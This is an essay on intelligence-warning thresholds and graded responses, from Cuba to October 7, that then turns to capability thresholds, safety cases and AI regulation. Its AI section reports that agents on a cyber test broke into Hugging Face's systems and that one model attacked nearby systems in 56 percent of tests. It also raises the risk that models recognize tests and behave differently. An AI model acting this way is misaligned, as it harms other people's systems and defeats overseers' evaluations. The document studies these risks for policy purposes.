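There is some evidence that accountability improves forecasts. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Forecasters who were held accountable did better than those who weren't, and holding them accountable for accuracy made their forecasts more accurate. A tournament can't reproduce the fear of a congressional hearing, but the results suggest that holding people responsible for outcomes need not make their judgment worse.

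Scoring works less well for rare attacks. An analyst who believes the chance is 1 percent has an expected Brier score of 0.0099 for reporting 1 percent and 0.0100 for reporting zero. The difference is too small to discourage anyone from rounding down, even though a 1 percent chance may be enough to justify a cheap precaution. Managers under pressure can also improve their unit's average by adding easy questions. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) gives a cautionary example from the food company Heinz, where division managers who earned bonuses only when profits rose learned to adjust the timing of shipments.

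Because some attacks matter far more than ordinary events, Tetlock and Mellers would let elected leaders choose how heavily a score should penalize misses and false alarms. Analysts would then have no excuse for inflating a probability because the danger is grave, and leaders who wanted to act on a 1 percent chance could defend that choice in public without pressing anyone for a higher estimate. Tetlock and Mellers doubt that politicians would want the job. Few would want to be on record as accepting any risk of missing a radiological attack on an American city, but refusing to accept any such risk, taken literally, means accepting any number of false alarms.

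## Matching the standard of proof to the size of the response

A government can partly avoid the tradeoff between missed attacks and false alarms because its leaders usually have several responses to choose from in a crisis, each with its own action threshold. It can fly an extra reconnaissance mission on evidence too weak to justify calling up the army. The earlier formula compares only one response with doing nothing.

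### A threshold for each step

Suppose again that an attack on unprepared forces would cost 100. The government can order extra reconnaissance, a partial alert or full mobilization. Each larger response includes the smaller ones, so the costs and savings in the table are totals.

| Response | Cost (C) | Share of loss avoided (q) | Saving if an attack comes | Threshold against doing nothing | Threshold against the next smaller step |
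|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra reconnaissance | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5 | 2% | 2% |
| Partial alert | 1 | 0.2 | 20 | 5% | 6% |
| Full mobilization | 10 | 0.5 | 50 | 20% | 30% |

A leader should use the last column. Moving from reconnaissance to a partial alert costs an extra 0.9 and saves an extra 15 if an attack comes, so it is worthwhile when the probability of attack is above 0.9/15, or 6 percent. Moving from a partial alert to full mobilization costs another 9 and saves another 30, so the threshold for that step is 9/30, or 30 percent.

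If the chance of attack is 25 percent, the expected loss is 25 from doing nothing, 22.5 from mobilizing, and 21 from a partial alert. A leader who compared mobilizing only with doing nothing would therefore mobilize too early.

Using a single threshold for every response does worse than setting one for each. A government that does nothing below 30 percent misses a useful partial alert whenever the chance is between 6 and 30 percent. If it instead mobilized whenever the chance was above 2 percent, it would lose 11.5 on average at a 3 percent chance, nearly four times what it would lose by doing nothing.

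Separate thresholds also make some arguments about evidence unnecessary. Two officials who put the chance of attack at 8 percent and 25 percent should both order the partial alert. They need to settle their disagreement only if one of their estimates rises above 30 percent.

The table understates the value of reconnaissance because it counts only the losses that a little extra notice would avoid, not the value of what the government might learn. Suppose the chance of attack is 10 percent. Reconnaissance has a 90 percent chance of finding a buildup if an attack is coming, and a 5 percent chance of appearing to find one if no attack is coming. Photographs of a buildup would raise the chance of attack to 67 percent, enough to justify mobilizing. Photographs showing no buildup would lower it to about 1 percent, too low for even a partial alert. If the government can still mobilize after the photographs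 come back, flying first and then deciding has an expected loss of about 6.9, compared with 9 for ordering a partial alert immediately.

### Photographs of Cuba

In Cuba in 1962, the evidence justified the smaller responses before it justified the largest. With the table's invented figures, the 25 percent chance of missiles in the CIA's replay would justify reconnaissance and a partial alert, but a public confrontation with the Soviet Union had to wait for photographs.

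Grabo writes that because President Kennedy needed proof for the confrontation, it "really did not matter" what the intelligence agencies thought, only that they collected the data to show whether the missiles were there. She is right about the confrontation, but what analysts thought did matter for the reconnaissance. Officials decide where to send aircraft partly by what analysts think they might find, so an estimate that missiles are unlikely gives them less reason to look.

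Leaders tend to want facts for small decisions as well as large ones. Grabo cites Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that wrote the national estimates, and Roger Hilsman, later the State Department's head of intelligence. They found that policy officials trusted basic factual intelligence most, thought current reporting compared poorly with the daily newspapers, and trusted estimates least. The officials felt they could speculate as well as the analysts. But a strategic warning is nearly always an estimate, and leaders who refuse to act on any estimate may never order the small measures that would give them facts.

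Someone also needs the authority to order those measures. Grabo describes a growing tendency for the highest officials to take over minor decisions. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Kennedy personally reviewed the progress of American convoys on the autobahns to the city. He had good reason, since an incident on the road could have started a war. But when every small precaution needs a president's approval, each one takes up the president's time, and an officer who would readily send a plane may hesitate to ask permission.

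### Preparing the response before the warning

A threshold is of little use if nobody has decided what to do when the evidence crosses it. George and Holl (1997) named this gap in the title of their report, *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*. They observed that specialists disagree about which preventive measures work but agree that such measures need early warning to have any chance. But a government can have early warning and still do nothing with it.

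In a paper for the CIA's center for intelligence analysis, Jack Davis (2003) reports that some observers saw the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a case of "inconvenient warning." In such cases, officials accept the analysts' judgment but are less committed to it than they would be to their own conclusion, so they balk at the burdens of acting on it.

Davis would judge warning by how much damage it helps to prevent rather than how accurately it predicts. He compares a government to a homeowner who can't know when a burglar will come. Good lighting will deter some burglars, and strong locks will stop others. An alarm won't keep out a determined burglar, but it will encourage him to grab what he can and run. If the neighborhood becomes more dangerous, the residents can add patrols. None of these precautions requires the homeowner to predict a particular burglary, and the more expensive ones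 can wait until the risk has grown.

Davis proposed that analysts and policy officials share the work of warning, with officials taking part well before a crisis. Officials would tell analysts which developments they feared most, help choose the indicators, and join in monitoring them. Analysts would set out the benefits and drawbacks of possible responses, but officials would still choose among them.

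He imagines a friendly government that analysts expect to survive because they assume its security forces are loyal. Analysts who wanted to test that assumption would look for discontent among junior officers. They could read informal newsletters, listen to church sermons, and follow the price and quality of rice, which usually reflect the popular mood and affect the officers' own families.

Davis doesn't attach a response to each indicator, but a government could easily do so. It might agree in a quiet year that a sharp rise in the price of rice will lead to more reporting from the provinces, and that hostile sermons in garrison towns will lead to a review of the embassy's evacuation plan. This would also help with a complaint Davis heard from officials, that periodic warning reports took too little account of the wrenching shift in resources they would require. A warning tied to the evacuation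 plan would require only a specific, manageable task.

Davis acknowledges a risk in this arrangement. He cites Vietnam in the 1960s and Central America in the 1980s as reminders that officials and analysts don't always keep their roles separate. An official who helps choose the indicators can pick ones that will probably never appear, and so never have to carry out the response. Analysts can guard against this by recording their own probability estimate separately, so that others can see when the danger has grown but the official indicators have not changed.

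### Plans that wait for certainty

Many military plans link warning to response but start much too late. Copple describes a planning session at which an American officer suggested that the plan define "unambiguous warning." Everyone agreed, but after more than 90 minutes of increasingly bitter argument, the officers disagreed more than when they began.

In a 2025 interview, Copple distinguished ambiguous warning, in which a government knows that something is coming but isn't sure what or when, from unambiguous warning, in which it knows what will happen, when and how. A plan that requires unambiguous warning before anyone acts applies the standard of proof for a major war to even its smallest precautions. Copple would treat unambiguous warning as "nice to have" instead of a "must have," and would base plans on the adversary's posture and readiness to fight.

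In Copple's account of Pearl Harbor, radar operators on Oahu detected a large group of aircraft at 7:02 a.m., about an hour before the attack began. The officer who took their call assumed these were American bombers due from the mainland and told the operators to disregard them. He didn't radio the planes to check, which would have taken almost no effort. Checking could not have saved the fleet by itself, but it might have given gun crews most of an hour's warning.

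An enemy can also exploit a plan that waits for a clear sign. In 1973, after calling up reservists for what looked like its yearly exercise, Egypt announced that it had released 20,000 of them. The announcement fitted the belief that the exercise was ending, and Israel put off its own call-up. Any fixed trigger has this weakness if the enemy can guess it, but precautions that begin earlier and draw on several kinds of evidence are harder to evade.

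Copple writes that for every Ukraine, where American intelligence was right, there have been dozens of surprises like Pearl Harbor. Like Grabo's and Betts's cases, this count leaves out the ambiguous warnings after which nothing happened. The argument is therefore convincing for the small steps in a plan, but it doesn't establish how much evidence should be required for the large ones. In the table, full mobilization is worthwhile above a probability of 30 percent, when the warning would still be ambiguous.

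Plans should also specify a probability rather than a level of confidence. Copple reports that analysts associate unambiguous warning with high confidence and ambiguous warning mostly with moderate confidence. However, an analyst can be highly confident that the chance of attack is 10 percent. That judgment justifies a partial alert, but a commander who hears only "high confidence" might mobilize the whole army.

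### Ukraine, 2021–22

Copple considers Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 a case in which each kind of warning worked. American and British intelligence warned their governments three months ahead. Large numbers of Russian forces then moved toward the border from Russia's central and western military districts. On 19 February, five days before the invasion, field hospitals stood near the border, which an army on exercise has less reason to set up.

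The invasion still surprised Germany and France. Copple attributes this to their refusal to believe that President Vladimir Putin was serious, which is a little unfair to the French, who had a reason for their doubts. Their chief of defense staff, General Thierry Burkhard, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that French intelligence had expected conquering Ukraine to be monstrously expensive for Russia, which had other options. The French were right about the expense but wrongly assumed that Putin saw it too, much as American analysts in 1962 had assumed that Moscow would see the risk of putting missiles in Cuba.

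The governments also responded differently. In January 2022 Britain sent Ukraine anti-tank missiles, while Germany declined to send weapons and offered 5,000 helmets. Their estimates of the danger explain only part of this. Germany had long been reluctant to send arms into conflicts, and a government can believe a warning but still reject a particular response to it.

The memory of Iraq gave allies another reason for doubt. When Secretary of State Antony Blinken described Russia's preparations to the UN Security Council on 17 February, he acknowledged that some people questioned American information because earlier intelligence had been wrong. He said he had come to prevent a war, not to start one. It is hard to tell how much Iraq influenced the French and German judgments, because the belief that an invasion would be irrational could have led to the same judgments on its own.

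Blinken's distinction affects how much evidence the allies needed. In 2003 the United States asked them to accept its intelligence as grounds for an invasion, whereas in early 2022 it asked them to prepare sanctions and support a threatened country. If the 2022 warning had been wrong, the allies would have wasted some planning and perhaps some missiles. An ally that had learned from Iraq to demand very strong evidence for a war could have accepted much weaker evidence for these steps without being inconsistent.

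Even a heavily discounted warning could have justified some preparations. Suppose an ally initially put the chance of invasion at 10 percent and, remembering Iraq, thought the Americans were only twice as likely to issue such a warning if an invasion was coming as if none was. The warning would still have raised its estimate to about 18 percent. That would have been enough to justify planning to evacuate its citizens, though perhaps not arming Ukraine if the ally thought weapons could provoke Russia.

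### Israel, 6–7 October 2023

Israel had less time and weaker evidence when Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, prepared to attack in October 2023. Eyal and Ben Kimon (2026), in *October 7*, list five signs that reached military intelligence and Southern Command, the army headquarters responsible for Gaza, on the night before the attack:

- Hamas activated dozens of SIM cards across Gaza.
- Its rocket units moved in unusual ways.
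- Its anti-tank forces changed their deployment.
- Senior Hamas officials behaved suspiciously.
- Its military chief, Mohammed Deif, entered a tunnel that Hamas had prepared as an emergency shelter.

Military censors cleared the details about Deif's tunnel and the anti-tank forces for publication only in 2026. Officers found a separate explanation for each sign. Decades earlier, Grabo had seen skeptics defeat warnings in the same way.

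Some of the explanations were reasonable. According to Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, which reports the army's inquiry, officers pointed out that similar things had happened many times. Leaks from a recent cabinet meeting had suggested that Israel was considering killing Hamas leaders, and a commander who expects an assassination attempt has good reason to go underground. The border had also been so quiet that Friday that one duty intelligence officer had nothing to put in the daily report.

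The signs were therefore weaker than they look now. If the initial chance of a major attack that weekend was 0.5 percent, and the five signs together were only five times as likely before an attack as on another tense night, the chance would have risen to about 2.5 percent. That is far too low to justify mobilization, but according to the table it is enough to justify extra reconnaissance, and some useful precautions would have cost even less.

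#### What the commanders ordered

At 3:03 a.m., Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet, warned other security bodies that several Hamas brigades were activating their phone networks and that, together with other signs, this "could point to Hamas offensive activity" (Michigan Public, 2025).

A phone call woke the army's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, at 3:20 a.m. Ilnai (2026), in *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7*, reports that Halevi wrote at the top of a page, "Do not think this is nothing." In a call that ended at about 4 a.m., the head of Southern Command, Yaron Finkelman, told him everyone agreed that the likelihood of an attack in the coming hours was almost zero. Halevi approved an additional drone and asked for a ground force at Zikim Beach by daybreak, another at the mouth of a known Hamas tunnel, and whatever further reinforcements Finkelman thought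 best.

These were small steps on weak evidence, as the series of thresholds implies, but few of them were carried out. Israel National News, citing Israel's Channel 12, reports that Finkelman's instructions to raise the alert level of the air defenses and add a battery of Iron Dome rocket interceptors were not carried out. The army reversed a decision to move attack helicopters to a base in the south. The Jerusalem Post reports that nobody executed Halevi's order for more drone surveillance, for no known reason. He had also ordered an aircraft moved closer to Gaza, but middle managers did not think it urgent and scheduled the move for around 8 a.m., about an hour and a half after Hamas attacked at 6:29.

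Southern Command recalled brigade commanders from holiday leave but not the battalion commanders, who lead soldiers in the field. The army also did not change the readiness of the Gaza Division's 671 soldiers. According to Ynet, 157 of them died in the fighting that day.

#### Why they did so little

Part of the reason was secrecy, because Israel was watching the SIM cards without Hamas's knowledge and sudden movements might have given this away. Commanders also feared a "miscalculation," in which Hamas might mistake Israeli precautions for an attack and respond. Ilnai reports that Shlomi Binder, a senior operations officer, phoned an air force official at 3:30 a.m., told him there were warning signs and asked him to avoid anything conspicuous. The official went back to sleep until the sirens woke him.

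The army had lost sources this way before. Some years earlier, an intelligence officer in northern Israel had learned of a planned rocket barrage and warned local security coordinators by text message. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group planning it, intercepted the texts, realized that Israel was listening and shut down the channel. One unnamed former senior officer gave Ilnai his opinion that Halevi cited the secrecy of sources mainly to keep control of decisions. Wanting to protect sources or wanting to keep control would have led to the same cautious orders.

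The cost of a response should include the loss of any source it exposes, and that loss can change which response is best. If any visible step would expose a source worth 5, the partial alert in the table would cost 6 and full mobilization 15, and the partial alert would never be the best choice. Below about a 33 percent chance of attack, the government should limit itself to quiet reconnaissance, and above that it should mobilize. Commanders who expect every visible precaution to destroy a valuable source therefore have some reason to wait until they are fairly sure of an attack.

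This defense fails if there are useful precautions the enemy can't see. The army's inquiry concluded that the army could have raised readiness without compromising its sources. Officers could have woken the soldiers inside their bases and phoned the battalion commanders without moving any tanks. Suppose Halevi had put the chance of such an attack at only 1 percent, and that having the soldiers awake and armed would have saved a tenth of those who died. Waking them would then have saved one soldier's life, on average, for every six or so nights like that one, and most armies would accept that much lost sleep to save a life.

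Commanders also underestimated how large an attack could be. According to The Jerusalem Post, Finkelman and his intelligence chief considered three explanations for the SIM cards around midnight: a vague but not very serious attack, an exercise, or a raid by at most dozens of fighters at a few points. Halevi worried about the beach and the tunnel. DW reports that Israeli planners had expected a ground invasion to come from at most eight points on the border, but Hamas had more than 60 routes.

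In the formula, this was a mistake about L. If an attack would cause a loss of 10 instead of 100, every threshold in the table is ten times as high. Reconnaissance is worthwhile only when the chance of attack is above 20 percent, a partial alert only when it is above 60 percent, and full mobilization never. Commanders who expected a raid could therefore do very little and still think they were responding in proportion. To avoid this, analysts have to report the chance of each kind of attack separately, including the unlikely but enormous one.

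The people who could have ordered a larger response were asleep. Halevi did not wake Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu or the defense minister, Yoav Gallant. Both have since said, with hindsight, that they might have advised more defensive measures. Eichner (2026), in *Netanyahu says he wasn't awakened to avoid 'miscalculation'*, reports a dispute over why Netanyahu was not woken. Netanyahu said it was to avoid a miscalculation. Former officials replied that this distorted the term, and that his intelligence aide had reasonably let him sleep because the prevailing assessment was that Hamas was at routine readiness. Whoever is right, waking a leader is one of the smallest steps a government can take, and the largest responses may be impossible without it.

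### When a small step replaces a large one

A serious weakness of graded response is that a small step can become a substitute for a large one, because a leader who has ordered something feels that the danger has been dealt with. Halevi's measures may have had this effect. By the end of the call he had an answer to each of the worries on his page, and nobody had raised the alert level. This evidence is only suggestive, because officers who thought an attack almost impossible might not have done more in any case.

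Stopping too early is hard to notice because a partial response still looks better than doing nothing. At a 40 percent chance of attack, the table gives an expected loss of 33 for a partial alert, 40 for inaction and 30 for full mobilization. At 80 percent, the figures are 65, 80 and 50. A leader who stays with the partial alert as the risk rises can still point to the losses it would avoid, even though its expected loss goes from 3 above that of full mobilization to 15 above. Each small step also gives the leader a good reason to wait, since it makes sense to see what the drone finds before waking anyone else.

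The small steps can also fail. If a commander orders one more drone, subordinates may treat the order as routine and not launch it, while the commander still believes it is in the air.

A leader can reduce both dangers by planning the next step when ordering the first. The order should set a time to review the evidence, early enough for the larger response to work, and state what evidence would justify that response. At 4 a.m. on 7 October, Halevi could have asked for the drone's findings by 5 and told Finkelman to wake the battalions if it had detected movement near the fence or had not taken off. The missing drone would then have been a reason to wake the soldiers.

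Such conditions should usually require leaders to make a decision, rather than trigger the response automatically. If two armies fear each other, an automatic rule could cause one side to respond to the other's precaution, as in Schelling's model of mutual fear. But a leader who decides against the larger step should have to give a reason, and having already taken a smaller one, such as sending a drone, should not count as a reason.

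## Who has to prove what about dangerous AI

People often disagree about whether a danger from AI exists at all, such as whether a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, whereas officials who doubt a warning about an army usually agree that the army exists. Nobody is known to have killed large numbers of people with a model's help in this way, so there is no base rate for estimating the risk. Warning analysts have long said that waiting for proof of an attack can mean waiting until it happens, and the same could be true of an AI disaster.

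A company can test its AI model before releasing it, whereas an intelligence service can't run tests on a foreign army. An AI developer can therefore sometimes show that its model is too weak to pose a particular kind of danger, which no foreign government could show about its own forces. However, the developer also designs and interprets the tests, and it loses money if the results are alarming.

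Several companies have set *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The burden of proof depends on what a company has to do when tests for those abilities are inconclusive.

### Safeguards without a finding of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model needed them, though it had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required the protections if a model reached a threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below that threshold. This is a rule-out standard, like the one the United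 Nations applied to Iraq.

The protections included *classifiers*, programs that monitor requests and answers and block a narrow class of weapons information. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to keep thieves from copying the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and the model needs to work. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, so that copying the large file would take long enough for someone to notice. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It also wanted to practice using them before they became essential, which would be useful even if Opus 4 turned out not to need them.

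OpenAI made a similar decision that July about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs for its users. It rated the model "High" in biology and chemistry in its *ChatGPT agent system card*, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. One employee, quoted by Fortune (2025), thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and sending some to experts for review. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the rating in *Risky Business* as a precaution other developers should copy.

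Both companies still released their models. They responded to doubt about the danger with fairly undemanding measures, so their decisions don't show that either company would apply the same standard if it had to give up a release. The decisions also don't show that the models were dangerous, just as Iraq's incomplete declaration didn't show that it had weapons.

### Anthropic's biology judgments in 2026

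Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026. According to *RSP Evaluations*, the new version puts less weight on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. The company now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1. In November, it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

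Some of the evidence comes from trials, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), in which people used Mythos 5.2 on demanding scientific tasks. In a task involving bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5. But the model did not supply all the judgment of a specialist. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often exaggerated how original a minor variation was.

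Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably did not cross CB-2, but asks what result would have shown that it had. The question matters because, when a threshold is described only in words, a company can see the results before deciding how much evidence of danger to require. Anthropic could answer by, for example, publishing in advance the feasibility score that would change its judgment. Mowshowitz also doubts that the method would catch a sudden advance before it happened.

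Small trials make it hard to rule out danger. If none of 16 independent attempts produced a workable plan, the true success rate could still be as high as about 17 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Larger trials would narrow the range, but they need many skilled people. MCNAIR's review of the public evidence on the earlier Mythos 5.1 points out that Anthropic depends on such labor-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of was from May.

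The definition of the threshold has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to describe a model that could assist moderately resourced teams backed by experts. It now describes one that could functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The new wording is easier to test, but it also seems to set a higher bar, so a model that falls short of it might still have met the old one.

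Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 concluded that the model had not reached CB-2 but acknowledged some uncertainty. Under the 2025 rule, uncertainty about a threshold was enough to trigger the next level of protection. Anthropic now appears to ask whether, on balance, a model has crossed CB-2, so doubt alone no longer triggers that protection. The change is less dangerous because Anthropic kept its existing biology safeguards.

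### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* distinguishes two levels of danger. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical model could open unprecedented ones. High models need adequate safeguards before release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Critical models also need them during development, because a model can do harm before the public has access to it if it is stolen or acts on its own.

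On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. After a few days of preliminary tests, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

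In further tests reported in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed ones. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

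OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. That was only 27 days after the first announcement. The release did not break the company's rules, because a Critical rating doesn't forbid one. The rating changes what OpenAI has to establish, from whether the model is dangerous to whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

The evidence for the safeguards was encouraging but incomplete. In tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal rate above 90 percent is not enough by itself, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried eight times would have about an even chance of getting past the refusals. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and watches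 for suspicious accounts, so this calculation is only weak evidence about the whole system.

OpenAI had also seen models do damage without a malicious user in an earlier incident, when agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and then built a test that tempted models to attack nearby systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack in 56 percent of the tests when it lacked its production safeguards, and Astra never did. This is good evidence of improvement, though a model might behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested.

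OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews such evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders decide. They can delay a product quickly without convincing a court. They also bear much of the loss from a delay but only part of the loss from a disaster, which gives them a reason to accept weaker evidence of safety than the public would want.

### Arguing that a system is safe

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer carries the burden of proof. British regulators have long used safety cases for nuclear plants, and extended them to offshore oil after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people. The operator has to identify what could go wrong and explain why the precautions would be adequate.

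Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four arguments a developer might make about AI:

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- It could cause one, but the controls around it would stop it.
- It would behave safely even if it were capable of doing harm.
- Other AI systems that people have good reason to trust judge it to be safe.

The inability argument, that a model can't do the dangerous thing, is the simplest, and Anthropic relied on it for Sonnet 3.7. It no longer applies once a model has that ability. For Astra, OpenAI had to argue instead that its controls would work and that the model would respect limits. These arguments need different evidence, because capability tests don't show how a model will behave.

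Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much of the form of a safety case. It argues through numbered claims that a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model is unlikely. These include the claims that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that they are very unlikely to have severe undetected faults in their aims, and that the company has thought of the important ways things could go wrong. The report also lists reasons the argument might fail, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. A critic can dispute a particular claim and ask how the conclusion would change without it.

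Writing the argument down also exposes gaps in the safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, recounts the report's disclosure that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months in exchanges with contractors. Anthropic downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. Anyone whose argument relies on a safeguard has to show that it passes tests and that it is switched on everywhere it matters.

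Even a long safety case can be worthless if its writers assume from the start that the system is safe. A British Nimrod surveillance aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for some thirty years. They were relying on what Betts would call normal theory. An AI company could make the same mistake by treating past releases that caused no disaster as proof that its precautions work. Independent reviewers who can demand more evidence would help, especially if the company can't choose or dismiss them.

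### What California and the European Union require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires less than a safety case. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing such risks. They must also publish summaries of their assessments when they release a new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state.

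SB 53 does not require a developer to convince the state that a model is safe before releasing it. It requires companies to disclose evidence but does not specify how good that evidence must be. A company whose tests are inconclusive may release the model if that is consistent with its own framework. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to follow the framework or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, but it has to prove the violation.

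An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by forbidding developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill did not draw on enough empirical analysis of AI systems.

The European Union puts more of the burden on developers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can try to rebut this with "sufficiently substantiated arguments," but if the European Commission finds them insufficient, the stricter duties apply. The presumption is easy to administer because regulators can estimate computing power before they know what a model can do. However, it can miss small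 models that are dangerous and cover large ones that are harmless.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act are compulsory. Signatories have to decide in advance what level of systemic risk is acceptable, leave a safety margin and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. They must also give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies their decision in detail and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

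This resembles a safety case, but the developer still proposes the standard of proof and is the first to judge whether it has met that standard. A model can reach the market without the AI Office's approval. If the developer wrongly claims that a model is safe, the written justification at least gives regulators a specific claim to challenge, which is much more useful than a general promise to be careful.

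### Imminent danger or presumed danger

Two 2026 proposals in the United States assign the burden of proof in nearly opposite ways. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

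Such a rule would protect companies from officials who wanted to punish them or who panicked after bad press. A block could also take a useful product away from millions of people, so there is a good argument for making the government explain its decision to a judge.

The word "imminent" is harder to defend, because a danger can be probable long before it is imminent, as Grabo said of attacks. A model that could help terrorists make a new pathogen might pose a serious risk for years without anyone knowing of a particular plot. If a court took imminence to mean a plot already under way, the government would have to wait for the equivalent of tactical warning. By then somebody might have copied the model's weights, and a court order could not recall the copies.

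The government would also depend on the company for much of its evidence. In a criminal trial, the prosecution carries the burden partly because the state is far more powerful than the defendant and can search for evidence. A regulator may know less about the technology than the AI company, which also has the model. If the government must prove danger, it therefore needs strong powers of inspection. Otherwise, a company could win by not examining its own model too closely.

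The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is based on a presumption of danger. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The government would only have to show that the ban covered a particular system, not that the system was about to cause harm.

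| Rule or proposal | What happens if nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer can release it, subject to its own published framework |
| EU code of practice | The developer must justify calling the risk acceptable before going ahead |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The government can't block it |
| Sanders-Casar bill | The model remains illegal if it has a banned trait |

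A presumption of danger makes most sense when a mistake would be irreversible and nobody knows how to test for the danger in advance. If a system could escape human control, officials might not get a second chance to ban it. But banning a trait is a large response, and how much is lost depends on how many harmless systems also have the trait. *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published by Reason in November, criticizes the bill on this point. If the bill's list of banned traits covers products people already use safely, supporters have to show that the other systems it covers are dangerous enough to justify losing those products.

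A law could also change the burden of proof as the stakes rise. It could require a developer to justify releasing a model with safeguards, and to provide stronger evidence before releasing one without them. The government could be allowed to impose a short pause on suspicion but have to meet a high standard for a permanent ban. The short pause would be especially useful if the government also had the right to inspect the model.

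### The argument over evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma." AI can advance so quickly that policymakers have to act before there is much evidence about a risk. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or make protection impossible. The report notes that governments and companies have started to use two partial remedies. One is to agree on measures that new evidence of risk would trigger, and the other is to require developers to show evidence of safety before a release.

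In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora, Chayes and colleagues (2025) argue that governments should base AI policy on scientific understanding and systematic analysis. They worry that poorly founded rules will miss the real harms or burden people for no benefit. They also want governments to generate more evidence by encouraging evaluations before models are released, requiring more transparency, protecting outside researchers who look for flaws, and monitoring what happens after release.

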